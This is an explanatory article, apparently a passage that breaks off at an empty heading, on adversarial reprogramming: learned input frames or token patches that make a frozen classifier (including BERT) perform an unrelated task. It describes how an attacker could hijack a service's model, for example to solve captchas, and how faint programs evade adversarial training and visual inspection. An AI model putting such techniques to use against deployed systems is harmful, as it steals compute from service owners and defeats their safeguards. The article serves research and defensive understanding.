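# Adversarial reprogramming: making a trained classifier perform an unrelated task through its inputs

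## How a fixed classifier can be given a new task

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network do a task it wasn't trained for, without changing the network. Whoever reprograms it adds the same pattern to every input and assigns new meanings to the outputs. The idea came from computer security. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took networks trained to name objects in photographs and made them count squares and read handwritten digits. They worried about theft, since an attacker might turn the classifier behind an online photo service into a free solver of captchas, the picture puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts. Other researchers soon saw the technique as a cheap way to reuse expensive networks, and Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, surveys it as a tool for fields with little data.

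Both groups rely on the fact that a network trained only to classify photographs can perform a different task when the right border is placed around the picture. Whether this means the network could already do far more than it was trained to do depends on details of the method.

### Classifiers, scores and training

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one label from a fixed list. For most of the networks in this literature, the list comes from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the competition version in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one by hand with one of 1,000 object categories, none of which contains another. The 2012 edition has about 1.4 million images. A classifier trained on it can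 output only those 1,000 labels, which include "goldfish" and "ostrich" but not "seven".

The network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of computing units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one more number (its bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces one score per label, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), the highest of six scores, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and the second highest, 1.2, becomes 0.10.

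Training sets the weights and biases, which start as random numbers. A network in that initial state is called untrained. For each labelled photograph, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.30 if that probability is 0.74, and 2.30 if it is 0.10. The procedure then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent.

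Gradient descent can adjust a classifier's input as well as its weights, because the loss depends on both. Reprogramming keeps every weight fixed and uses gradient descent to find changes to the input pixels that lower the loss.

### The wrapper

The vocabulary varies a good deal from paper to paper, so some fixed terms help. The source network is the finished classifier, whose weights stay as they are. Its original task is the one it learned in training, and the new task is the unrelated one that somebody now wants from it. The program is the learned pattern or transformation that applies in the same way to every input of the new task. (It is not software in the usual sense, only numbers.) The label map is the rule that turns the source network's outputs into answers for the new task. Program and label map together form the wrapper, which is everything outside the source network, and the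 whole system is

```
answer = label map( source network( program( input ) ) )
```

Elsayed and colleagues write the reprogrammed classifier as h_g(f(h_f(x))), where f is the source network. Chen describes an input transformation layer and an output mapping layer around a frozen model. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the same three-part composition for a wider family of methods that includes prompting language models.

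A label map can be arbitrary. For the square-counting task, Elsayed and colleagues let the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. These labels are unrelated to the numbers, so the program has to make the network output the right label for each count. Chen also requires that the new inputs fit inside the source network's inputs and that the new task have no more labels than the old one. The usual measure of success is reprogramming accuracy, the share of unseen examples of the new task that the wrapped network classifies correctly. With ten equally common answers, random guessing scores 10%.

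### The 2018 recipe

Take the counting task with Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier that accepts colour images 299 pixels square. The pictures of squares are much smaller, 36 pixels on a side. The first step is to place the small picture in the middle of a blank large one. The second is to fill the border:

```
frame        = tanh(W ⊙ M)
framed image = small picture on blank background + frame
```

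W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. It is separate from the network's weights, which are frozen. M is a mask that is 0 over the central patch and 1 everywhere else. The operator ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry, so the frame is zero where the small picture sits. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the rescaled photographs the source network was trained on. Elsayed and colleagues note that the method does not need the mask, which they used to make the pictures easier to look at.

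The third step is to choose W by minimising, over the training examples of the new task,

```
−log P(mapped label | framed image) + λ‖W‖²
```

The mapped label is the ImageNet label that the label map pairs with the correct answer, so the network should classify a picture of three squares as "white shark". The first term is the classification loss from above, computed on the framed image instead of a photograph. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of W, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.01 for the counting task). It discourages extreme values that would fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Gradient descent then adjusts W, for up to 100,000 steps in the counting runs, while the source network's weights stay fixed.

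The end result is a single picture frame. To use it, the attacker pastes a new picture into the hole, sends the combined image to the network and looks up the answer that matches its output, so the network does nearly all the computing. The frame itself contains 264,315 adjustable numbers, all fitted to the new task.

This form of training requires the gradient, and therefore the weights of the source network. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, must use repeated queries to estimate which changes to the input would help. Chen describes methods for doing this.

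Reprogramming differs from several similar techniques. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained network, but it changes some or all of the weights, which reprogramming never does. A linear readout is a label map that scores each new answer with a learned weighted sum of all the source network's output scores, whereas the 2018 label map is fixed by hand and only the frame is learned. An ordinary adversarial example is a change, typically a slight one, computed to make a classifier get a particular image wrong. A program is one pattern used for all images, can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, and yields correct answers that the attacker did not know beforehand.

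### Why a linear network will not do

Adding a constant pattern to the input sounds too weak to change what a network does, and for one class of networks it is. Suppose the source network is linear, meaning that its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. Split the inputs into the part that carries the new data, x, and the part that carries the program, θ. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the output splits the same way:

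```
output = v₁·x + v₂·θ
```

The second term has the same value for every input, so changing the program has the same effect as shifting the network's bias. This can push the network towards one answer or another, but it cannot change v₁, the weights that determine how the data affect the output. Adding linear layers makes no difference, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, as Jurafsky and Martin show by multiplying out the layers.

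Reprogramming has to exploit the network's nonlinearities, which make a unit's response to the data depend on its other inputs. Ordinary adversarial examples rely less on nonlinearity, because an attacker can often fool a deep network by treating it as if it were linear.

A frame like those used in 2018 only shifts the biases in the first layer, as Elsayed and colleagues say, because its pixels are the same for every input. In a network with nonlinear activations, that shift determines which units are active when the network receives the data.

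### A network small enough to check by hand

The smallest standard example of a network that needs its bends computes XOR, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Jurafsky and Martin give a version with two hidden units, taken from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow (the same Goodfellow), Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Let the inputs x1 and x2 be 0 or 1, let s = x1 + x2, and give each hidden unit an extra input, p1 or p2, for a program to use:

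```
h1     = ReLU(s + p1)
h2     = ReLU(s − 1 + p2)
output = h1 − 2·h2        (read as "yes" if above 0.5)
```

Everything except p1 and p2 is frozen. With both at zero this is the textbook network. Other settings make it compute other things:

| Program | Output at s = 0 | Output at s = 1 | Output at s = 2 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 = 0, p2 = 0 | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) | XOR |
| p1 = 0, p2 = −1 | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) | 2 (yes) | OR |
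| p1 = −1, p2 = −1 | 0 (no) | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) | AND |

The second row shows the mechanism most clearly. In the XOR network, h2 cancels the answer when both inputs are 1. Setting p2 to −1 keeps the total inside h2 at or below zero, so ReLU outputs zero for every input. Without the cancelling, the network computes OR. In the third row, h1 also stays off unless both inputs are 1.

Without the ReLUs, the output is 2 − s + p1 − 2·p2, so a program can change only the constant. Changing the constant moves the cut-off, which lets the network switch between "neither input is 1" and "not both are 1". No program can make it compute XOR, OR or AND, because those need an output that rises somewhere as s grows, and the −s term makes this one always fall.

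The network with ReLUs also has limits, and they can be listed in full. Of the sixteen possible yes/no functions of two binary inputs, eight depend only on the sum s, and suitable values of p1 and p2 produce seven of those. The eighth, "the inputs are equal", is the opposite of XOR and requires the outputs yes, no, yes as s goes from 0 to 2. No program produces that pattern, because the output can rise and then fall as s grows, but cannot fall and then rise. Keeping the XOR values of p1 and p2 and reversing the label map, so that "yes" means an output of 0.5 or below, does produce it.

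Reprogramming cannot make the network compute the remaining eight functions, which treat the two inputs differently. The simplest is "report x1". The input pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give s = 1, so every later number in the network is the same for both, whatever p1 and p2 are and however one reads the output. Jurafsky and Martin point to this merging of the two cases as the step that makes XOR solvable, but it also discards the information about which input was 1, which these eight functions need.

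Different frozen weights impose different limits. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a network, also with two hidden ReLU units, for the rule "if x then y, else z". If x is the program and y and z are the data, the network outputs y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. This network can easily select a single input because its weights already contain a switch.

If the program may do more than add constants, it can multiply x2 by zero before the XOR network receives it. Then s equals x1, and the network outputs x1. This is a cheat, because the program has solved the task and the network only passes the answer along.

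### Where the ability comes from

Nobody can list the reachable functions of a real classifier. Finding a good program proves that the wrapped system can do the new task, but a failed search proves much less, because gradient descent may have missed a good program. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether their weaker results came from a failed search or from the lack of a good program. Success is also hard to interpret, because the accuracy measures the whole system and some of the computation may happen outside the source network, as in the cheat with x2.

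Studies differ on what makes reprogramming work. Ye and colleagues' definition requires the new task to fit the features that the network learned in training. But *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, networks with random weights can be highly reprogrammable, and long training can leave a network where no program beats guessing. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) got strong results without training a program, by using a label map that takes in all the output scores. They complain that researchers usually evaluate the program and label map together, so a poor score may mean either that the outputs lack the needed information or that the label map fails to extract it.

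In each demonstration, the ability to do the new task could have come from the source network's structure (which would be the same with random weights), from the training that set the network's weights, or from the wrapper fitted to the new task afterwards.

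## The first demonstrations: counting squares and reading digits

The 2018 experiments help separate these possibilities because they used a constant frame and a hand-made label map, so only the source network computed anything from the picture. Elsayed and colleagues took six ImageNet classifiers from a public library, three from the Inception family and three ResNets. These classifiers label between 75.6% and 80.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers used a separate frame for each combination of network and new task.

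### Counting squares

Each counting picture shows one to ten white squares, each nine pixels wide with a black outline, placed at random on a grid with 16 positions. Elsayed and colleagues tested every frame on 100,000 sampled pictures. Accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99% across the six networks.

However, nearly every test picture must have appeared many times in training. Sixteen positions allow only 58,650 different pictures with one to ten squares, and training used between 4.8 and 20 million samples, depending on the network. The scores therefore show that a frame can make a network give the right answers on a fixed collection of pictures, but not that the network can count squares in pictures that weren't used in training.

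Counting is also an easier task than it sounds. Nine-pixel squares fill a 36-pixel canvas exactly, four by four, so one well-chosen pixel in each cell reveals whether a square is there. Adding up those 16 pixels, suitably rescaled, gives the count s. A linear classifier can then pick the right answer by giving each candidate number k the score

```
score(k) = k·s − k²/2
```

With three squares, the scores for two, three and four are 4, 4.5 and 4, so three wins. The frame is the same for every input, so it cannot calculate these scores. The source network has to calculate them, or something equivalent, using weights it learned from photographs of things such as sharks and ostriches.

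### Digits and small photographs

The other two tasks use standard collections with separate test sets. MNIST consists of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and nobody's handwriting appears in both sets.

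Elsayed and colleagues reused the ten labels from the counting task and trained each frame for 400 passes through the training set. Reprogramming accuracy on the test digits was between 95.0% and 97.5%. For every network, accuracy on the training digits was within 0.6 percentage points of its test accuracy, and for three networks it was slightly lower, so the frames had not simply memorised their examples.

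CIFAR-10 is harder. It contains 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Even after more than a thousand passes through the training photographs, the six networks reached only 58.6% to 69.1% on the test set, though this is far above chance. The frames fitted even the training photographs poorly, reaching only 60.0% to 73.1%, so poor generalisation explains little of the low test accuracy. Later work suggests that the wrapper limited the scores, since Li and colleagues report 63.0% for a smaller ImageNet network with a random label map and 86.2% with a linear readout.

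The results for the six networks are weak evidence about which design is easier to reprogram. All three Inception networks beat all three ResNets at counting and on CIFAR-10, but their frames also trained on many more samples in those two tasks (20 million against at most 8 million for counting, 90 million against 54 million for CIFAR-10). On MNIST, where every frame had the same amount of training, neither design consistently beat the other.

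### What direct training achieves

An accuracy of 97% on MNIST is less impressive when compared with the results of ordinary classifiers trained directly on the digits. LeCun and colleagues list results for dozens of methods. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) gives scores on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 for a linear support vector machine, a common linear classifier.

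In a fully connected neural network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units for different patches share the same weights, so an edge detector, for example, works anywhere in the image. All six source networks of 2018 are convolutional. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained one network of each kind on both collections. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, tried to make fully connected networks perform as well as possible.

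| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 88.0% | – | LeCun and colleagues |
| Linear support vector machine | 91.8% | 40.3% | *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.0–96.9% | – | LeCun and colleagues |
| Fully connected network | 98.7% | 59.3% | Ivan |
| Fully connected network, improved | – | 69.6% | Lin and colleagues |
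| Convolutional network | 99.5% | 88.9% | Ivan |
| Frame around a fixed ImageNet network | 95.0–97.5% | 58.6–69.1% | Elsayed and colleagues |

On MNIST, the reprogrammed networks are about as accurate as nearest neighbours, a method that finds the most similar training digits and copies their label. An ordinary fully connected network does better, as does LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 that got 0.95% of the test digits wrong. With the best frame, a reprogrammed network gets about two and a half times as many wrong.

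MNIST is easy enough that sophisticated methods have little room to outperform simple ones. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, checked which digits a single linear boundary can separate without errors. In the training set, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits can be separated this way. The exceptions are pairs that people also find similar, such as 3 and 5 or 4 and 9. But no digit can be perfectly separated from the other nine combined, which is why linear classifiers still make errors.

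The reprogrammed networks beat the linear classifiers by between 3 and 10 points. The nonlinear processing that produced this gain must have happened inside the source network.

For CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues compare their scores to those of typical fully connected networks, citing Lin and colleagues. The comparison is fair, since Lin and colleagues got 56.8% from a network with fairly plain training and 69.6% after several refinements, a record at the time for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged. Adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training photographs raised this to 78.6%. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) got 54.2% to 58.1% without such copies.

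With a frame and a fixed label map, a network built for photographs performs about as well on CIFAR-10 as one with no built-in structure for images, even though the source networks are convolutional and had already learned from over a million photographs, many of them of animals and vehicles. Bachmann and colleagues trained a small ResNet from random weights on CIFAR-10, with altered copies of the images, and it reached 93.2% accuracy.

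### The shuffled digits

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the digit results depended on a resemblance between digits and photographs. A network that detects edges in photographs already has part of what it needs to read the strokes of a digit. The researchers applied the same random rearrangement to the pixels of every digit, which makes a digit look like static, and trained new frames. The networks reached 96.8% to 97.2% accuracy, and four of the six did better than on ordinary digits. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that transfer of knowledge from photographs to digits does not explain reprogramming, and that reprogramming across unrelated kinds of data is likely to work.

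Shuffling the pixels removes less than it seems to, because some classifiers don't depend on pixel order. In a linear classifier, if pixel 10 moves to position 300, its weight can move there too, and the weighted sum stays the same. A nearest-neighbour classifier adds up differences pixel by pixel, so the order doesn't matter there either. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the same is true of fully connected networks. Ivan's experiment supports this. The fully connected network scored 98.7% on ordinary digits and 98.6% on shuffled ones, and 59.3% on CIFAR-10 with or without shuffling. A classifier can therefore score higher on shuffled digits than any of the reprogrammed networks without using spatial structure.

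Convolutional networks do lose accuracy, because their units detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and the shuffle separates those pixels. The size of the loss depends on the task. Ivan's convolutional network, retrained on shuffled images, dropped from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 88.9% to 57.3% on CIFAR-10. Ivan's explanation is that a fixed shuffle destroys local patterns such as edges but preserves what the members of a class have in common and what sets the classes apart. The network even made similar mistakes on the shuffled photographs, still confusing cats and dogs most often.

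The shuffle has to be the same for every image. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ran a comparable test on a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing gives a 50% error rate. With one shuffle for all images, a fully connected network's error stayed at about 3%, while a ResNet-50's rose from 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0%. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, both networks' error rates were close to 50%.

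So the control supports a narrow version of the 2018 conclusion. The source networks did not need strokes or edges to reach 97% on MNIST. They may not have made much use of them in the ordinary digits either, since a convolutional network that relies on shapes ought to lose accuracy when the shapes disappear, and ResNet-50 gained 2.2 points. (Elsayed and colleagues give a single score for each network, without repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.)

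Elsayed and colleagues shuffled only MNIST, but testing the broader conclusion requires a task in which the arrangement of the pixels matters, and MNIST is a poor choice for that. Shuffled CIFAR-10 would have been a stricter test. How far accuracy fell would have shown whether the reprogrammed networks were using spatial structure.

Earlier training on photographs could help in ways that don't depend on the photographs resembling the new images. Five of the six networks did far worse on ordinary digits when their weights were still random, so the training supplied something useful, even if it was not knowledge of shapes.

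### A hardened network and less visible programs

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against adversarial examples. The network's owner generates such examples and adds them to the training data, so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an adversarially trained Inception V3 to read digits, and it scored 97.52%. The ordinary Inception V3 scored 97.53%, a difference of one digit in 10,000, although its frame was trained for 400 passes through the digits instead of 500.

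They suggest that the defence did not help because it prepares a network for small changes, and a frame is a large one. It may also protect only the kind of data it was designed for. The second explanation seems plausible to the extent that adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answers steady on photographs, which puts little constraint on how it responds to a digit inside a frame. The evidence comes from one network on one task, and the defence was not designed to stop reprogramming.

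The attack does not need a conspicuous border. In further trials with Inception V3 and MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues found that much smaller frames still worked, as did programs faint enough to be nearly invisible, though both were less accurate. They also shuffled the digit's pixels, made the digit and the program faint, and added both to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The result looked almost like the original photograph, so the owner of a photo service could not rely on spotting such inputs by eye. The network could still classify the hidden digit, again with lower accuracy.

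### How much the frame brings

The full-sized frame is large compared with the task. An input image has 268,203 values, of which the digit takes up 2,352, leaving 265,851 for training to adjust. A linear classifier, which reads the same digits with mediocre accuracy, needs one weight for each combination of the 784 pixels and ten answers, plus ten biases. That makes 7,850 adjustable values, so the frame has about 34 times as many.

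A linear classifier's weights multiply the digit's pixels, whereas the frame's values only change the conditions under which the source network processes the digit, as p1 and p2 did in the XOR network. The frame therefore doesn't necessarily contribute 34 times as much to the classification as the weights do.

The frame must supply the information about digits, because it is the only part of the system fitted to MNIST. This includes the information that a closed loop should produce one label and a single upright stroke another.

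The frame has plenty of room for that information. The correct answers for all 60,000 training digits amount to about 200,000 bits, and the frame has 265,851 values. The accuracy on unseen digits rules out a mere list of memorised answers, but it doesn't show how much of the skill at reading digits comes from the frame and how much was already in the network. The smaller frames are some evidence that the task doesn't require all 265,851 values, though their lower accuracy suggests that the extra ones help.

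## Demonstrations across text, sound, DNA and proteins

The 2018 frame suits pictures because pixels are numbers, so learned constants can be placed beside them in the same input. Sound recordings are also numbers. A number can't be added to a word, so a program for text has to convert each input into something else, and in doing so it may end up doing part of the task. Chen lists 14 studies of reprogramming, including one that used a photograph classifier to detect fraud in financial transactions. The cases below start with a program as simple as the frame and end with one that rewrites the whole input.

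### A speech network for sensor readings

In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) reprogrammed a small network that recognises spoken commands such as "yes" and "up". The network has about 200,000 weights, was trained on about 106,000 recordings of 35 words, and classifies 96.9% of test recordings correctly. Its input is one second of sound, represented as about 16,000 numbers. The new tasks involved time series, which are sequences of measurements such as sensor readings or electrocardiograms.

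The program is a one-dimensional version of the 2018 frame. A time series of 24 to 2,709 values goes into the longer input, sometimes in several copies, and learned constants fill the rest. A more complex transformation did not notably improve results. The label map needs no training. It randomly assigns each answer an equal number of the 35 words (17 each if there are two answers), and an answer's score is the average probability of its words.

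Yang and colleagues used 30 data sets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. The reprogrammed network beat the best published accuracy on 13 of them and matched it on six. Its mean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published results. It did worse on all three sets of electrocardiograms, by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The researchers point out that the comparison can be unfair to their method, because the best earlier method differs from one data set to the next. But they also reported the best of 50 settings of their own for each data set.

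Their other comparison, with the same speech network fine-tuned on each task, is less useful. The fine-tuned network's mean accuracy was only 57.6%. On a two-class set of robot sensor readings it scored 34.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the fine-tuning probably went wrong. The network reached 100% on four data sets, all among the 13 wins, so those four wins are weak evidence for reprogramming in particular.

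Still, as with the 2018 frame, only the source network computes anything from the data. The main experiments don't include an untrained network, so they can't show whether training on speech mattered.

### Words and DNA letters as image patches

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) gave text and DNA to four ImageNet classifiers. Three were convolutional networks (ResNet-50, Inception V3 and EfficientNet-B4), and the fourth was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model does with words. The new tasks were to separate positive from negative reviews (on Yelp and the film site IMDB), to sort news stories and encyclopedia entries by topic, and to answer two questions about DNA.

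The program stores one square patch of learned pixels for each token (a word or a DNA letter). To convert a sequence, it looks up each token's patch and lays the patches out in reading order on an image 384 pixels wide. The image can hold 576 patches that are each 16 pixels wide. Shorter sequences get larger patches, which worked better in early trials.

The researchers build a fixed label map by feeding the source network a blank image, ranking the ImageNet labels by score, and assigning them to the new answers in turn until each answer has ten. An answer's score is the highest score among its ten labels.

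### One DNA sequence, from letters to label

Genes contain stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out before using the gene's instructions, and stretches called exons, which it keeps. In the splice-junction task, the classifier labels each 60-letter DNA sequence by whether it contains an exon-to-intron boundary, an intron-to-exon boundary, or neither.

Suppose a 60-letter sequence starts with CAGGTAAG. Each patch is 48 pixels wide, the largest multiple of 16 that leaves room for all 60 letters. This gives eight rows of eight patches, whereas only 36 patches would fit at 64 pixels. Each patch has 48 × 48 pixels in three colours, or 6,912 learned numbers. The patch for C goes in the top left corner, followed by the patch for A, then the patch for G twice, and so on. The first eight letters fill the top row, and the ninth starts the second. Copies of a padding patch fill the last four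 places.

The network processes this picture like any photograph and produces 1,000 scores, of which 30 are used. The labels that ranked 1st, 4th, 7th and so on for the blank image stand for "exon to intron", the 2nd, 5th, 8th and so on for "intron to exon", and the 3rd, 6th, 9th and so on for "neither". If the label that ranked 7th now has the highest score of the 30, the answer is "exon to intron".

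Training works as it did for the frame and uses 2,700 labelled sequences. The program, including the padding patch, has about 35,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 2018 frame.

This program responds to the data, but only one letter at a time. The patch for G is the same whatever letters surround it, so the program cannot detect a combination such as GT. It puts the two patches side by side, and the source network has to detect the combination.

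### What the patches achieved

The second DNA task is to tell whether a stretch of 500 letters wraps around a protein called histone H3. For comparison, Neekhara and colleagues trained four ordinary classifiers from scratch. Two use only counts, one of single letters and the other of runs of up to three letters. The others are a small convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sequence one token at a time in each direction and keeps a memory of the tokens it has processed.

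| Classifier | Splice junctions | Histone H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of single letters | 51.4% | 75.7% |
| Counts of short runs | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Convolutional network from scratch | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| LSTM from scratch | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Patches, vision transformer | 95.3% | 82.6% |
| Patches, Inception V3 | 95.1% | 80.3% |
| Patches, ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| Patches, EfficientNet-B4 | 92.0% | 80.2% |
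| Patches, untrained Inception V3 | 91.2% | 64.2% |
| Patches, untrained ResNet-50 | 48.6% | 73.0% |
| Patches, untrained EfficientNet-B4 | 50.2% | 51.2% |

The splice-junction scores are some of the best evidence in this literature that a source network helps solve an unrelated task. Letter counts are nearly useless for classifying splice junctions, and the program can't combine letters, yet three of the four reprogrammed classifiers outscored every model trained from scratch.

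It is less clear how much of this ability depends on training on photographs. The untrained Inception V3 got only 19 fewer of the 490 test sequences right than the trained one, and it beat the small convolutional network whose weights had all been trained on DNA. In that case, most of the ability seems to come from the network's structure and from patches fitted to its random weights. But the other two untrained convolutional networks got only about half the sequences right, and Neekhara and colleagues found that the untrained vision transformer did much worse than the trained one on both DNA tasks.

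The H3 results are weaker. All four reprogrammed networks did worse than the two neural networks trained from scratch, and the best of the four beat the method based on counts of short runs by less than four points.

The text tasks can mostly be solved without using word order, since classifiers that only count words score between 88% and 97%. The three convolutional networks did slightly worse than word counting on three of the four tasks. The patch for "awful" can carry a mark that means "negative", so the network only has to count the marks. The vision transformer did about as well on these tasks untrained as trained, and the best IMDB score came from an untrained one.

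Neekhara and colleagues also tried removing the source network, instead averaging the patches of a sequence and feeding the average to a linear layer. This classifier can use only the proportion of each token in the sequence. It fairly tests what the wrapper has learned about single words, but it cannot succeed where order matters.

In one further experiment, the researchers made the patches faint and added them to an ordinary photograph, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range. Splice-junction accuracy fell by half a point at most, and H3 accuracy by five or six points. In another, they sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics using the probabilities of just three ImageNet labels, which a linear readout converted into 14 scores. The vision transformer still reached 96.3% accuracy, and ResNet-50 reached 83.2%. So Chen's condition that the new task have no more labels than the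 old one applies only to fixed label maps.

### Proteins through English language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Several groups have fed such strings to BERT, a language model that learned from English text by filling in hidden words. BERT represents each of the 30,522 words and word pieces in its vocabulary as a vector of 768 learned numbers.

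Melnyk, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2022), in *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling*, used BERT to design parts of antibodies. An antibody grips its target with a few short loops, and the task is to propose amino acids for a missing loop, given the rest of the chain. In front of BERT, the program turns each amino acid (or one of ten auxiliary symbols) into a weighted mixture of English words:

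```
vector for amino acid a = θ(a,1)·E(1) + θ(a,2)·E(2) + … + θ(a,30522)·E(30522)
```

E(1), E(2) and so on are BERT's own word vectors, and the θ values are learned. A linear readout then converts BERT's scores for English words into scores for amino acids. Together, the program and the readout have about 1.8 million trainable parameters.

Having to mix English token vectors restricts the program very little. BERT has 30,522 of these vectors with only 768 entries each, so some mixture of them will produce practically any vector. This is nearly equivalent to choosing 30 new vectors freely, which would take 23,040 numbers. English can matter here only through BERT's later layers.

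The two measures of success, recovery and diversity, trade off against each other. Recovery is the share of amino acids in a proposed loop that match the real loop. Diversity is the average share of positions where two proposals for the same antibody differ. Choosing amino acids at random would score about 5% on recovery and 95% on diversity, so diversity means little by itself.

On the longest and most variable loop, the reprogrammed BERT recovered 32.6% of the amino acids, with a diversity of 67.4%. A fully fine-tuned English BERT had 35.6% recovery and 59.8% diversity, and ProtBert, a model trained on millions of proteins and then fine-tuned, had 41.5% and 14.5%. Melnyk and colleagues take 30% recovery as the minimum for a useful design, which the reprogrammed model narrowly exceeds. When the models filled three loops at once, the gap was wider, with 42.4% recovery for the reprogrammed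 model and 57.6% for ProtBert. All of these tests were computational, and the researchers warn that the designs may fail in the laboratory.

Vinod, Chen and Das (2025), in *Reprogramming pretrained language models for protein sequence representation learning*, classified proteins using English models trained for tasks such as telling positive from negative sentences. They represented each amino acid as a mixture of a few English word vectors and used a fixed label map, in which "positive" might stand for "toxic". For tasks whose answer is a quantity, they also learned cut-offs between labels. They used whichever English model worked best for each task. On six of eight tasks, accuracy was higher than or similar to that of the best specialised model.

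That result replaces a stronger claim in the first version of the paper, which had the same title. There, Vinod, Chen and Das (2023) wrote that reprogramming performed best on every task, although their own scores contradict this. In sorting proteins into 1,195 types of fold, the reprogrammed model got 24.1% right, compared with 26.5% for a model trained on 31 million protein sequences and 24.5% for an LSTM trained from scratch. Reprogramming's most striking success was on toxicity, where it scored 96.1%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained on proteins and 68.9% for the LSTM.

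Both versions also claim high data efficiency, defined as accuracy divided by the number of protein sequences used in training. The 2023 abstract claims an advantage of up to 100,000 times, and the 2025 abstract up to 10,000 times. The 2023 scores work out to an advantage of about 3,800 times at most. The measure doesn't count the English text BERT was trained on, so it favors any method that reuses a model from another field.

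Vinod and colleagues credit similarities between proteins and English, such as both having a few very common items and mostly rare ones. An untrained BERT would be the obvious test of that explanation, but neither they nor Melnyk and colleagues include one in their main comparisons. The fine-tuning results don't settle the question either, because Vinod and colleagues report poor results from fine-tuning an English model on their tasks, while Melnyk and colleagues, who first gave BERT new vectors for the amino acids, got better recovery from fine-tuning than from reprogramming.

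### Text rewritten as other text

All the programs so far handle tokens one at a time or ignore the data. An earlier study, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018), used a program that can combine neighbouring tokens. The source networks were LSTMs and convolutional networks that classified questions by type of answer (a person, a place, a number), surnames by language, or film reviews as positive or negative. The new tasks were to classify surnames from five languages, classify questions, and separate positive from negative Arabic tweets.

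The program replaces each token with a word (or a character) that the source network knows. To choose the replacement for token i, it considers a window of five tokens:

```
scores(i) = θ₁[t(i−2)] + θ₂[t(i−1)] + θ₃[t(i)] + θ₄[t(i+1)] + θ₅[t(i+2)]
```

Each term is a learned list with one number for every word in the source network's vocabulary. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities, and the program draws the replacement from these. Picking a single word is an abrupt step that gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so during training the program feeds the network a blend of words, which gradually sharpens into one. The label map is fixed and one-to-one, as in 2018. (The researchers also trained programs from the network's answers alone, with lower accuracy.)

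These programs can be very large. The one that feeds surnames into the question network has 5 × 66 × 1,205, or about 400,000, adjustable numbers. The one that feeds Arabic tweets into the film-review network has nearly 48 million, and only 1,600 tweets were available to train it.

| New task | Trained source network | Untrained source network | Networks trained from scratch | One-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
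| Surnames | 97.0–99.7% | 44.3–93.1% | 99.8–99.9% | 71.5% |
| Questions | 95.2–97.6% | 28.2–80.0% | 96.7–98.3% | 83.8% |
| Arabic tweets | 83.5–88.3% | 50.0–84.3% | 87.3–88.8% | 74.8% |

The one-layer network is a small convolutional classifier with the same five-token window as the program. Neekhara and colleagues included it because reprogramming would be pointless if a network that small did as well. Since every program for a trained network beat it, they conclude that the program uses what the source network has learned.

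### How much the program does by itself

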